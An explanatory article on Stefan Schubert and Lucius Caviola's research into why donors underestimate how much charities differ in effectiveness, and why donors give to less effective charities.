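# Stefan Schubert's research on the psychology of effective giving

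## Why generous people give to less effective charities: the question and the researchers

Americans give about 2% of their country's gross domestic product to charity each year, but little of that money reaches the charities that do the most good with it. Since the late 2010s, Stefan Schubert, a philosopher and psychology researcher, has studied why, mostly with the psychologist Lucius Caviola. Both take their question from effective altruism, a philosophy and movement that began around 2010 and tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and time. Most of their experiments, though, are on ordinary people outside the movement.

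Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, call the problem "the puzzle of ineffective giving". Donors make real sacrifices to help others, yet choose charities that save fewer lives, or otherwise do less good, than other charities could with the same money. People rarely shop this way. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, remark that it would be bewildering to see someone pay $100,000 for a phone when a $1,000 one was on sale. "Ineffective" describes the gift's impact, not the donor's motive, which may be very kind.

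Giving USA (2026), a foundation that publishes yearly estimates of American philanthropy, estimated that giving totaled $617.20 billion in 2025. About 5% of it, $33.02 billion, went to international affairs, which likely includes many of the charities that help the world's poorest people. About a quarter went to religion. A churchgoer who pays for a new church roof is probably not trying to save as many lives as possible, so gifts like this are less puzzling. Schubert made a similar reservation in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, when he said that much giving is very ineffective "at least if effective altruists are right". Ineffective giving is most puzzling among donors who say they want to help others as much as they can.

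### How researchers measure effectiveness

Cost-effectiveness, or effectiveness for short, is how much good a charity does with a given amount of money. The simplest measure is the cost of saving one life. If a charity prevents 200 deaths with $1 million, it saves a life for $5,000. A charity that needs $50,000 per life is a tenth as effective. Caviola and Schubert mostly use lives saved to explain effectiveness to their experiment participants.

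Counting lives saved is too crude for comparing medical treatments in general. A rescue that adds one year to a life counts as much as one that adds fifty, and curing a painful disease that kills nobody counts for nothing. Health economists therefore use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good that year is. A year in full health counts as 1. To find the weight for a year with some disease, researchers usually ask patients how many years with it they would trade for one healthy year. If the answer is two, a year with the disease counts as 0.5.

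In an example from Schubert and Caviola, $10,000 cures a patient of that disease, and the patient then lives for 40 years. The gain is 40 × 0.5 = 20 QALYs, or 2 QALYs per $1,000. Another $10,000 saves a different patient from death, and this patient lives for 10 more years in full health. The gain is 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs, or 1 per $1,000, so the first treatment is twice as effective even though it doesn't save a life.

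QALYs cover only health. For charities that work on education, the arts or homelessness, some economists propose the well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which measures well-being as a whole. In their review of the field, *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (2021), Caviola, Schubert and Greene acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure these other causes. The disagreement is partly ethical, about how much weight to give to animals, future generations or the worst off, and partly practical. For example, curing children of parasitic worms may let them attend school, and a full estimate has to include what the schooling does for them later. It also has to subtract whatever would have happened anyway, for instance because another donor would have provided the money.

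Schubert and Caviola respond to this uncertainty by arguing that charities differ so much in effectiveness that rough estimates are enough. Donors don't need to know exactly how much good a malaria charity does to be fairly sure that it does more than a charity for sports facilities at American universities. This seems right as long as the gap between two charities is larger than the error in the estimates. The movement's own favorite example shows how large that error can get.

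### The guide dog and the eye operation

The example compares two ways of spending money on blindness. Training a guide dog for one blind person in a rich country costs about $50,000. Trachoma, an infectious eyelid disease common in parts of Africa and Asia, turns the lashes inward in its late stage, so that they scrape the eye and can eventually blind it. Surgery can stop this. In their July 2020 paper on donors' beliefs, Caviola and colleagues put the surgery at less than $50, so the price of one dog would keep a thousand people from going blind. In the 2021 review, treatment costs $100, so the same money would treat 500 people.

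Both figures are old, and so are the doubts about them. GiveWell (2009), an organization that evaluates charities, wrote on its page about trachoma that cost-effectiveness was difficult to assess, while passing on an estimate that $100 of surgery prevents between 1 and 30 years of blindness. The main difficulty is that many operations don't prevent blindness, because many patients would never have gone completely blind and in many others the condition comes back. In a January 2009 blog post, GiveWell (2009) assumed that the condition recurs in half of patients and that only 5% of sufferers go blind, and estimated a cost of well over $1,000 per case averted. An addendum to the post gives a more favorable estimate of one case of full blindness averted for every 6 to 20 successful operations. At $50 an operation, that is $300 to $1,000 per case, and the ratio of the guide dog's cost to the cost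 per case falls to between 50 and 170.

Schubert and Caviola have since revised the example. In their 2024 book, a guide dog still costs up to $50,000, but they compare it with cataract surgery, which can reverse a severe visual impairment for about $1,000, so the ratio is now 50. The passage is a little muddled because it introduces trachoma and then gives the price for cataracts, a different disease.

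The researchers' own figure fell from 1,000 to 50 in four years. The difference is still enormous, because the price of one guide dog, whose owner remains blind, would restore the sight of fifty people. But the first estimate was twenty times too high. If it had put surgery at 10 times as effective as a guide dog, a correction of this size would have reversed the ranking. The example is best read as an illustration. How far the best charities are ahead of average ones is a separate question with separate evidence.

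### Why study where people give

Most research on the psychology of giving is about how much people give and how to get them to give more. Schubert and Caviola study where the money goes, because a donor can do more good by choosing a more effective charity than by giving more. A donor who gives $500 to a typical charity can double the good it does by giving $1,000. Moving the original $500 to a charity ten times as effective would do as much good as giving $5,000 to the first one. Caviola, Schubert and Greene think that some donors could do 100 or even 1,000 times as much good by switching charities, whereas few people could be persuaded to give even twice as much.

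Changing people's choice of charity may also be hard. Schubert and Caviola cite a 2015 survey in which only 13% of American donors intended to give to different charities the following year, and only 9% had compared several charities before giving. But if 100 donors all gave the same amount and just one of them switched to a charity 100 times as effective, the group would do about twice as much good, roughly the same as if every donor had doubled their gift.

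The importance of choosing an effective charity depends on the effectiveness ratio, which is how many times more cost-effective the best charities are than an average one in the same field. If the ratio were 1.5, doubling a gift would do more good than switching to one of the best charities, and the usual focus on amounts would be sensible. Experts on global poverty estimate that the ratio is about 100.

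The question is also of theoretical interest. It is hard to explain why people give away 2% of national income if they care only about themselves, or why the money does so little if they simply want to help.

### Lack of knowledge or lack of motivation

Schubert and Caviola sort the possible explanations into epistemic and motivational obstacles. An epistemic obstacle is a false belief, missing knowledge or reasoning error that keeps a willing donor from giving effectively. Someone who thinks all honest charities do about the same amount of good has no reason to search for a better one. A motivational obstacle is a preference, feeling or social norm that leads a donor to a less effective charity even when the donor knows the facts. A person who lost a parent to cancer may give to cancer research even when they know that a malaria charity would do more good. In the 2018 talk, Schubert emphasized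 two such motives. One is "warm glow", the pleasant feeling that comes from giving. The other is reputation, since onlookers tend to think better of a donor who gives from spontaneous empathy than of one who deliberates.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers tell donors which of two charities does more good and explain why. Donors should choose the better charity if lack of knowledge is the whole problem, but the information should make no difference if preferences are the whole problem. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) built the experiments in *The many obstacles to effective giving* on this difference. They expected the information to lead more donors to choose the effective charity, but they also expected a good number to keep choosing the other one, however credible the information was.

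A result in between needs careful interpretation. Donors who hold out may prefer the other charity, or they may not believe what the researchers told them, which is why Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow also asked about beliefs separately. Donors may also show scope neglect, which means responding about equally to problems or benefits of very different size. In one study that the 2021 review cites, people offered about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 victims. Schubert's talk and the July 2020 paper class scope neglect as a cognitive bias, while the 2021 review lists it among the motivational obstacles. Either seems defensible, since these people had the numbers in front of them and yet would presumably agree that saving more lives is better. Because of scope neglect, a donor who hears that one charity is 100 times as effective and doesn't switch to it may still care about effectiveness.

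### Schubert and the collaborators

Schubert came to psychology from philosophy, with a doctorate from Lund University in Sweden and a master's degree in political science. According to an older biography, *Stefan Schubert*, he was then a postdoctoral researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), where he combined research with outreach on political rationality, and he founded the Swedish Network for Evidence-Based Policy. He next went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations. By 2018, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules*, he had moved to the Social Behaviour and Ethics Lab at Oxford. The psychologist Nadira Faber led the lab and was supervising Caviola's doctorate there. Much of the experimental work comes from this period.

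Schubert, Caviola and Faber published the first of the main papers, on how people judge human extinction, in 2019. Schubert and Caviola then published two papers on giving in 2020, one in March with Jason Nemirow and one in July with Faber, Elliot Teperman, David Moss and Spencer Greenberg. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who supervised Caviola's postdoctoral work, joined them for the 2021 review. Caviola is the first author of the review and both papers on giving, and Schubert is the first author of the extinction paper and the book, so "Schubert's research" here refers to their joint work.

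Oxford University Press published the book, *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, in 2024, and it is free to read online. Schubert had returned to the LSE by June 2023, when he started a newsletter. His most recent known position is at Effective Altruism Sverige, the movement's Swedish organization, which he names as his employer in an Institute for Futures Studies profile written after the book came out.

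### The authors' standpoint

Schubert and Caviola wrote their book "from the perspective that effective altruism is a desirable goal", and they compare actual human psychology with that ideal. They think that people in rich countries should put distant strangers in poor countries ahead of compatriots wherever this does more good. They know that many readers disagree, and hope that such readers will still want to know why people choose as they do. The 2021 review, by contrast, leaves open whether anyone ought to give effectively, and assumes only that saving and improving more lives is better than saving and improving fewer.

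The researchers' funding also comes from the effective altruism movement. Two of its programs, EA Funds and EA Grants, paid for Caviola's and Schubert's work on the review, whose authors declared no competing interests. In the book, Schubert and Caviola thank Effective Ventures Foundation and Open Philanthropy, both closely tied to the movement, for funding their research, and Effective Altruism Sweden for its help.

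The researchers' commitment to effective altruism is probably not much reason to doubt their experiments. A critic of effective altruism could check whether donors switch charities after learning the facts, and the researchers put their data, materials and analysis code for the July 2020 paper online. Schubert also told the 2018 conference, a friendly audience, that one of their early experiments had failed to support their hypothesis. The commitment matters more for their vocabulary. Calling a donor's attachment to a local hospice an "obstacle" assumes that the money should go elsewhere, which no experiment on donors can establish.

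## How much better donors think the best charities are

In their July 2020 paper, Caviola and colleagues tested whether people believe that charities hardly differ in effectiveness. Such a belief would be one of the simplest epistemic obstacles to effective giving. They asked only about charities that help the world's poorest people, and measured effectiveness by lives saved. Participants read about a Charity A with "the highest level of cost-effectiveness" and a Charity B with "an average level".

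The researchers first asked 168 Americans on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about the effectiveness ratio in three ways. Participants said how much money Charity B would need to save as many lives as Charity A saves with $1,000, and the median answer implied a ratio of 1.5. When asked directly how many times more cost-effective Charity A is, they gave a median answer of 2. Their estimates of what each charity would spend to prevent one death implied a ratio of 1.6. People who had donated in the previous year answered much like those who hadn't.

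Two hundred students on the Oxford campus answered the $1,000 question with a median ratio of 2. The median was 50 for 861 members of the effective altruism movement, and 100 for 45 experts on global poverty, who answered the direct question. The experts disagreed a lot, and a quarter of them said 14 or less. But three quarters of the public said 4 or less, so their answers hardly overlap with the experts'.

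Later surveys also found low estimates. Giving What We Can's *The general population cares more about effective giving than you might think* (2024) describes a survey of more than 1,000 Australians, who on average thought the best programs were only 1.44 times better than average ones. In April 2025 the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by the happiness they create per dollar, asked 1,999 Americans a version of the direct question, and the median answer was 3. The institute asked about happiness instead of lives saved, and about all charities instead of those for the very poor, so the small rise since 2020 may not reflect a change in opinion.

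The American public was also far too optimistic about charities in general, especially average ones. The median participant in 2020 thought that one of the best charities could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* currently lists costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, depending on the charity, so the public's figure for the best charities was 35 to 55 times too low. If the experts' ratio is right, an average charity needs at least $350,000 to save a life, so the public's figure of $150 was more than 2,000 times too low.

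### Why the guesses are so low

Caviola and colleagues suggest several explanations, none of which they tested. One is that people confuse effectiveness with overhead, the share of a charity's money that goes to administration and fundraising. Overhead doesn't vary enough to produce large differences in effectiveness. If one charity spends 10% on overhead and another 40%, they pass on 90 and 60 cents of each dollar, a ratio of 1.5. Most of the difference comes from what charities do with the rest of the money, including which diseases they treat and how.

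People may also be thinking of ordinary shopping, where similar products rarely differ in price by more than a factor of 1.5. A seller who charged 100 times as much as the competition would soon go bankrupt. But donors don't consistently give more to more effective charities, so an ineffective charity can survive for decades.

The public's optimism could itself be the cause. To accept a ratio of 100, someone who believes that an average charity saves a life for $150 would have to believe that the best charities do it for $1.50. This explanation fits the numbers well, and charities' publicity may be partly responsible for the optimism. GiveWell (2017) warns that charities often advertise misleadingly low costs, and quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on a campaign that told donors a $10 mosquito net can save a life. Most children who receive a net would have survived without it. GiveWell now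 estimates that a net costs about $6 and that saving a life with nets costs $5,500, or roughly 900 nets per life.

### How reliable the figure of 100 is

Caviola and colleagues treat the experts' median as the best available estimate of the true ratio, but it is a fairly weak benchmark. They looked for experts in the academic literature and in organizations that evaluate charities, and asked those experts to suggest others, a method that tends to find people who know each other and may think alike. Of the 78 people they recruited, 33 didn't finish the survey or said they weren't experts. The researchers also warned the experts that the question, written for lay people, might be underspecified, and asked them to interpret it as best they could.

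The word "average" was seriously ambiguous, since it could mean the median or the mean. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) illustrates this with a 2006 comparison of about 100 health programs in poor countries. Per $1,000, the median program prevented 5 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The mean was 23, because a few excellent programs pulled it up. The top 2.5% of programs averaged about 250, roughly 50 times the median but only 11 times the mean. An expert who knew these data could have answered either 50 or 11. The mean is probably the better comparison for a donor who would otherwise choose at random, since such a donor would sometimes pick an excellent program.

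80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organization that gives career advice, found a similar pattern in other large datasets on health, education, social policy and climate change. The top 2.5% of programs were roughly 20 to 200 times as effective as the median and 8 to 20 times as effective as the mean. But it thinks a donor choosing today should expect smaller differences, because all such estimates contain errors, and programs whose errors were in their favor are more likely to rank near the top. GiveWell checked one figure from the 2006 comparison and found mistakes that had put it off by a factor of about 100. The 2006 estimate for mosquito nets was 90 DALYs per $1,000, whereas GiveWell's 2022 estimate works out at about 6. Part of that drop is real, because other funders had already funded some of the best opportunities.

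After correcting for such problems, 80,000 Hours estimates that the best measurable programs are 3 to 10 times as effective as the mean, and considers the lower end more likely. When it includes work whose results are hard to measure in advance, such as research and lobbying, its estimate rises to about 10 times the mean, and perhaps as much as 100. It points out that the experts had estimated the single best charity, not the top 2.5%, and probably compared it with the median rather than the mean. It concedes that readers could reasonably prefer the experts' figure to its own.

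If the ratio were only 3, the public's guess of 1.5 to 2 would be a modest error, and "vastly" would not belong in the paper's title. But 3 seems too low, because researchers mostly study programs that somebody already thought promising, and ordinary charities may do worse. A ratio between 10 and 100 seems the most defensible, depending largely on what "average" means. Any ratio in that range would still make the public's guesses too low.

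Some recent estimates are much higher, but they compare a wider range of charities. Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025), in *Giving to others*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compared 24 evaluations of charities in well-being-adjusted life years. According to the Happier Lives Institute (2025), where Plant and colleagues work, the best charities did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as typical charities in rich countries. On the page about its public survey, the institute repeats this figure but also describes its top five charities as about 131 times as cost-effective as typical British ones, without explaining the discrepancy. Both figures include the large difference between working in poor countries and in rich ones, which the 2020 question left out. Plant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published evaluations of large, well-known charities, so it is hard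 to know what a typical charity achieves.

The figure of 100 has come to be used more loosely. The donation platform Giving Multiplier says on its page *Why effective giving?* that charity experts think the top charities are about 100 times as effective as "typical" ones, but the 45 experts had compared only charities for the world's poorest people.

### Whether the ratio changes what people give

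If low guesses cause ineffective giving, correcting them should make people give more effectively. In the paper's final study, 423 Americans imagined donating $100. They read about two fictional charities that distributed medicine against mosquito-borne infections in an African town. One charity had the highest level of cost-effectiveness and the other had an average level. Participants could give all $100 to the better charity, or give it $60 and the other $40.

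Among participants told nothing about how much more effective the best charities are than average ones, 37.3% gave everything to the better charity. The share was 38.0% among those told that the best are 1.5 times as effective, and 55.6% among those told that they are 100 times as effective. The first two shares are nearly identical, as one would expect if people already assume a ratio of about 1.5. But 44% of those told the ratio was 100 still split the money. Splitting loses about 40% of the good that the $100 could do at that ratio, compared with only 13% at a ratio of 1.5.

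The paper's online supplement, *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness*, describes five more experiments, which make the evidence less clear-cut. The table compares all six experiments. The dollar amounts are average gifts to the better charity.

| Task | Participants | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 to the better charity or split it $60/$40 | 423 | 38.0% gave all | 55.6% gave all |
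| Spend $50 of $100 to learn which charity is best | 236 | 14.8% paid | 60.0% paid |
| Divide $100 freely | 515 | $65.42 | $70.35 |
| Divide $100 freely, second experiment | 335 in both versions | $48.60 | $50.50 |
| The same, after learning that most people guess 1.5 | | $42.50 | $63.70 |
| Divide $100 between arthritis and cancer research | 302 in both versions | $53.01 | $48.95 |
| The same, with a graph of the health gained | | $56.26 | $68.03 |
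| Keep a $100 voucher or donate part of it to one charity | 518 | No significant difference between the ratios | |

Stating the ratio alone changed behavior in two of the six experiments. In the main paper, Caviola and colleagues mention "mixed evidence" from the supplement for cases where the two charities work on completely different causes. This understates the problem, because in the second experiment on dividing $100, every charity's description said that it saved children's lives. The final study may have worked better because its two charities were almost interchangeable, so participants had little besides effectiveness to base their choice on.

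### Scope neglect

The first experiment on dividing $100 is the most informative about scope neglect, because it tested four effectiveness ratios. Participants gave the better charity $64.21 on average when it was 1.05 times as effective as the other, $65.42 at 1.5 times, $70.81 at 10 times and $70.35 at 100 times. None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. Participants had understood and believed the ratio they read, since each group's median estimate of it afterwards was exactly right.

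A donor who cared only about saving lives wouldn't react to the ratio either, because giving all $100 to the better charity is best at any ratio above 1. But these participants gave about $30 to the weaker charity, so they also cared about something else, perhaps fairness. At a ratio of 1.05, the average participant's division did 98% as much good as giving everything to the better charity. At 100, it did 71% as much, a loss equivalent to more than $2,900 given to an average charity. The average participant gave the better charity only $6 more at 100 than at 1.05, though one would expect people who weigh fairness against lives to move a lot of money when the stakes rise that much.

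People seem to notice that one charity is better, but not how much better. Participants who heard no ratio gave the better charity $57.09, significantly less than those who heard a ratio of 10 or 100. (A reanalysis in the supplement gives this figure as $66.79, which is probably a misprint because it is hard to reconcile with the significant differences reported there.) In the voucher experiment, people gave more to a charity described as one of the most cost-effective than to an average one, but it didn't matter whether the gap between such charities was a factor of 1.5 or 100.

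Two kinds of help led participants to take the ratio into account. One was telling them that most people guess 1.5. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people have no definite belief about the ratio until someone asks, so 100 doesn't surprise them unless they see a lower number next to it. This is plausible, but the remark about other people's mistake may also have hinted at what the researchers were hoping for. About $6 of the $21 difference came from people giving less to the better charity when the ratio was 1.5, rather than more when it was 100. The other kind of help was a graph, with a short explanation, showing how much health each division of the money would produce. The researchers describe its effect as barely significant and aren't confident that it is robust.

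### When it makes sense to look for the best charity

The largest effect in the supplement was on participants' willingness to search for a good charity. Participants had $100 to give to one of five real charities. They knew that one was among the most cost-effective and the other four were average, but they didn't know which one. They could spend $50 to find out. 14.8% of participants paid at a ratio of 1.5, compared with 60.0% at a ratio of 100.

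A short calculation shows when paying is worthwhile. Let R be the effectiveness ratio, and measure the good done in average-charity dollars, so that $1 counts as 1 if it goes to an average charity and as R if it goes to the best one. A donor who pays has $50 left for the best charity, which yields 50R. A donor who chooses at random has a one-in-five chance of picking the best charity, so the expected yield is

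(1/5 × 100R) + (4/5 × 100) = 20R + 80 = 20(R + 4).

Paying is better if 50R is greater than 20(R + 4), which is true when R is above 2.67. At a ratio of 100, paying yields 5,000 and choosing at random yields 2,080. At 1.5, paying yields 75 and choosing at random yields 110, so it makes sense for a donor who believes the ratio is 1.5 not to search. All three American medians from 2020 are below the threshold, while the 2025 median of 3 is just above it. The false belief also tends to persist, because donors who never search are unlikely to find out how much charities differ.

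However, this depends on the price of $50. Even at a ratio of 1.5, $100 would do 150 units of good at the best charity and 110 at a randomly chosen one, so it would be worth paying up to about $27 to learn which charity is best. But this information is nearly free, since anyone can read GiveWell's recommendations online. A low guess can therefore justify not searching only if the donor expects the information to be expensive. Many donors probably do, or don't know that such lists exist, as only 10% of the Americans in the first study had heard of GiveWell. The cost of information seems to matter. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang* describes research in which donations did about 13% more good on average when someone else paid for the information.

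Beliefs about the ratio didn't fully explain participants' choices in this task. At a ratio of 100, 40% of participants declined to pay, although paying would have more than doubled the good they could expect to do. If they were relying on their own ability to spot the best charity, they were mistaken. Across both ratios, fewer than 5% of those who didn't pay gave to the best charity, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. About 17% of those who did pay still gave to a different charity.

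### Tests with real money

The donations in the paper's final study were hypothetical. In four of the supplement's experiments, the researchers made real donations based on participants' choices, which cost participants nothing. Only in the voucher experiment did they ask people to give up something of their own, and there the ratio had no effect. But just one of the 563 people recruited would receive the $100 voucher, so each person's decision involved about 18 cents on average.

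Single experiments in this field also call for some caution. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper in which René Bekkers and colleagues found that about 60% of replications in research on giving reached the same conclusion as the original study. Effects also tended to be weaker in the replications.

Newer donation experiments suggest that information can change where people give, although they don't isolate the effect of the ratio. Berge, Berge and colleagues (2026) gave participants information about effective altruism in an online experiment with real incentives. The information increased support for charities that work internationally but had no effect on donations to advocacy organizations. In the preprint *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans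 divided $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Compared with a control group, a written message from an AI model arguing for the foundation raised donations to it by 28.7%, and a conversation with the model raised them by 45.9%. This was a harder test than the 2020 experiments, because giving to the foundation meant giving less to a charity participants already liked.

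## Whether donors lack knowledge or prefer other charities

People who learn that another charity does more good may still prefer their original choice. Earlier research had suggested that a direct comparison is enough to change most people's choice. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) found that people who saw one charity at a time gave more if its overhead was low, whereas people who saw two side by side gave more to the more effective one. But Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Impediments to Effective Altruism* that such experiments typically compare charities for the same cause. Donors also choose between causes, and many people then pick the one they feel attached to, even when they know that another does more good.

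Berman and colleagues first asked 126 people how far various decisions should depend on personal taste rather than objective measures. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means purely taste, choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74) and well above choosing an investment (3.74) or a medical treatment (3.42).

In another experiment, 401 people imagined putting $250 into either a charity or a stock, chosen from 18 options on a website that rated each one. The top-rated charity attracted 32.2% of the donors, and the top-rated stock attracted 50.3% of the investors. Donors were slightly more confident than investors that objective ratings are possible, so distrust of ratings probably doesn't explain the gap. Donors also gave some weight to effectiveness, since only 5.6% would have picked the top charity by chance.

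People hold officials to a higher standard of effectiveness than donors. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people to imagine being either the president of a medical center or a donor to it, and to choose one of three departments to fund. Arthritis research had the highest rating for helping patients and cancer research the lowest. Participants who imagined being president chose higher-rated departments than those who imagined being donors. In a separate experiment, participants were much more critical of a president who funded the lowest-rated department than of a donor who did the same.

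One of the experiments is weaker than it may seem. Participants read about Mary, who felt connected to her local community and could pay either for job training there or for food for children in Africa. On average, they thought she should give locally. Schubert and Caviola write that the scenario clearly identified the more effective charity, but participants rated the African charity's effectiveness at an average of only 4.55 on a scale where 4 was neutral, so they can't have found it very clear.

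### Correcting misconceptions

Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow designed their 2020 experiments to measure epistemic and motivational obstacles together. In Study 1a, 404 Americans on MTurk completed six tasks, each with a more effective and a less effective option. Some participants read a text that corrected a common misconception and explained which option was probably more effective, and the others did not. Within each of these groups, some participants said where they would give, and others said which option they thought was more effective.

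The correction moved people toward the effective option in all six tasks, so false beliefs were part of the problem. Preferences also played a part, because in every task people chose the effective option less often when asked where they would give than when asked which option was effective.

Study 1b repeated the tasks with 199 people and less persuasive texts. This time everyone answered both questions, so the researchers could compare each person's choice with their belief about which option would save more lives. The last column of the table gives the gap between the two as Cohen's d, a standardized measure on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The figures cover both participants who received the correction and those who did not.

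| Less effective option | More effective option | Average choice after correction | Gap between belief and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low overhead, medium effectiveness | High overhead, high effectiveness | More effective | 0.49 |
| Local health charity | Foreign health charity | Less effective | 0.80 |
| Disaster relief | Recurring health problems in poor countries | More effective | 0.53 |
| Saving some lives for certain | Probably saving fewer, but more on average | More effective | 0.36 |
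| Splitting the donation | Giving it all to the more effective charity | More effective | 0.36 |
| One identifiable victim | Several unidentified victims | More effective, as it was without correction | 0.77 |

Whether a certain or a risky option is more effective depends on expected value. In an example from the 2021 review by Caviola and colleagues, one charity is certain to save one life and another has a 10% chance of saving 100. The second saves 0.1 × 100 = 10 lives on average, but many donors think the first is more effective. Disaster relief tends to be less effective because news coverage brings in money faster than charities can use it well.

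In Study 1a, the correction worked best for overhead and disaster relief, where many people had been wrong. Preferences mattered more for local charities and identifiable victims. In Study 1b, the correction also made the effective option more emotionally appealing in the other four tasks, but not noticeably in these two. Doubts about the experts don't seem to explain why people kept giving locally. Trust in the experts strongly predicted participants' choices in the task about risk (r = .60), but hardly predicted them in the task about local charities (r = .17, not statistically significant).

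In their book, Schubert and Caviola explain support for disaster relief differently. They write that people support it mainly because they prefer it, since they think it is about as effective as work on recurring problems. But if disaster relief is less effective, believing the two are equally effective is also a mistake, and correcting people made one of the biggest differences in this task. The paper's emphasis on false beliefs seems closer to the data.

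Participants in Study 1a agreed strongly that they wanted their donations to do the most good for the most people (6.06 out of 7 on average). Among those who had read the corrections, this wish predicted effective choices fairly well (r = .52). Among those who hadn't, the correlation was slightly negative (r = −.19, p = .05), perhaps because people who cared most about doing good relied on plausible but false rules, such as avoiding charities with high overhead. However, participants reported this wish after completing the tasks, so some who had just chosen the effective options may have overstated it to be consistent.

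### Choosing any charity in the world

The six tasks offered only two options each, but in Study 2b, 297 Americans could name any real charity to receive an imaginary $1,000. The researchers encouraged them all to look online first. They also told about half of them that most well-known charities are much less effective than the best ones, and gave them a link to GiveWell's recommendations. None of the 141 uninformed participants chose a charity that experts judged to be highly effective, compared with 63 of the 156 informed participants (40%). Study 2a, an earlier and smaller version, had almost the same result (0% and 41%).

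Most of the 60% of informed participants who still chose less effective charities had not accepted the information, or had not used it. Of all informed participants, 52% gave to a less effective charity and also named a less effective one as the most effective in the world. Only 8% gave to a less effective charity despite naming a highly effective one as the most effective.

Lack of knowledge and preference are hard to separate as explanations because each may lead to the other. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow suggest that people reject evidence that their favorite charity isn't among the best, so their preference produces a false belief. Participants who named one charity as the most effective but gave to another felt, on average, clearly more attached to the one they gave to. The researchers think a belief could also produce a preference. For example, people who believe that low overhead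 means effectiveness could come to like low overhead.

Members of the effective altruism movement, by contrast, overwhelmingly chose the effective option in all six tasks, with or without the correction. When they could give to any charity, 34 of 40 uninformed members (85%) chose a highly effective one. But the five experts who rated the charities were involved in the movement, so this figure partly measures agreement within it. Their involvement matters less when comparing informed and uninformed members of the public, because the same experts rated both groups' choices. Still, the 40% is the share of people who followed the movement's advice, and they gave more effectively only if that advice is right.

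### Why effectiveness counts for so little

In the 2021 review, Caviola and colleagues argue that the most fundamental obstacle may be the view that giving is a personal choice. Someone who chooses a charity as they would a restaurant has little reason to do research or question their assumptions.

Schubert and Caviola connect this view with responsibility. In one of their studies, participants imagined receiving leaflets from two malaria charities, one of which could save ten times as many children as the other for the same money. Most thought it wouldn't be wrong to give to the less effective one. Others imagined being able to save either one drowning child or ten others, and they were more inclined to think they were obliged to save the ten. A strong predictor of such judgments was whether anyone else could help. Donors can assume that other people will give, whereas nobody else is there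 to save the drowning children.

The emotions that lead people to help also tend to be narrow. People give to causes that have affected their own family, and to victims who are close to them. The book describes a study by Caviola, Everett and Faber in which participants divided $100 between a charity for dogs and one for pigs, and gave the dog charity $69 on average. People also tend to neglect future generations.

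A third obstacle is reluctance to rank causes. Choosing arthritis research over cancer research means leaving cancer patients with less, which many people consider unfair. They are much stricter about effectiveness when nobody loses out. Schubert and Caviola found that most people consider it wrong to save a small group when one could save the same group and others too. This helps explain why donors care about effectiveness within a cause but not between causes, and why they dislike overhead, which looks like waste.

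Finally, effectiveness does little for a donor's reputation. Onlookers can easily see how much someone gives, but rarely how much good it does. A rich person who gives nothing looks selfish, while one who gives to an ineffective charity looks confused at worst. Schubert and Caviola think the main problem is that people aren't rewarded for giving effectively, rather than that they're penalized for it. They find this encouraging, because norms have changed before, such as those on smoking and recycling.

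Reputation may matter less than this account implies. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) expected people to prefer donating publicly when two options were equally effective, but their participants preferred to stay anonymous. This may be because people disapprove of donors who publicize their own generosity, as the 2021 review notes they do.

### Giving Multiplier and other remedies

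According to Caviola and colleagues, the evidence that informing donors makes their giving more effective is mixed. Some studies found no effect, and others found one mainly among more altruistic or better-educated donors. Their review also discusses making an effective charity the default option, and "unit asking", in which fundraisers ask what a donor would give to help one person before asking about a group. Philosophical arguments persuade some people. In their book, Schubert and Caviola recommend starting with the few people already willing both to help distant strangers and to do so in the most effective way, in the hope that norms will gradually shift.

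The most developed remedy uses people's liking for splitting donations. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, asked Americans to name their favorite charity and then told them about a deworming charity that experts consider about 100 times as effective as typical charities. When participants had to choose between the two, 17.7% chose the deworming charity. When they could also split the donation equally, 51.6% did so and only 2.7% gave everything to the deworming charity. The deworming charity still received 76% more on average ($14.51, up from $8.23), and total giving didn't fall.

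Splitting seems to work because donors get diminishing returns from giving more to a favorite charity. In a further experiment, 31% of participants accepted a split that gave their favorite only 10%, and 46% accepted one that gave it 40%. Raising the favorite's share from 60% to 90% increased acceptance only from 59% to 64%. Participants who chose an equal split felt it supported a cause they cared about almost as well as giving their favorite everything.

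Caviola and Greene also tested matching funds that added more to a donation when a larger share of it went to the effective charity. The matching raised the amount given to the effective charity by 55%. Some participants were willing to use their own donations to match later ones, and they provided about four times the money needed for the matching.

Caviola and Greene then built Giving Multiplier, a website where donors divide a gift between any American charity and one from a recommended list. (Schubert coauthored the 2021 review, which presents the idea, but not this study.) According to EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier*, a reference page last edited in 2024, at least 10% must go to the recommended charity, and the site adds between 9% and 90%. In its first 14 months, the site raised more than $1.5 million, including over $1 million for recommended charities. Among donors who agreed to share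 their data, 73% hadn't previously heard of the recommended charity they supported.

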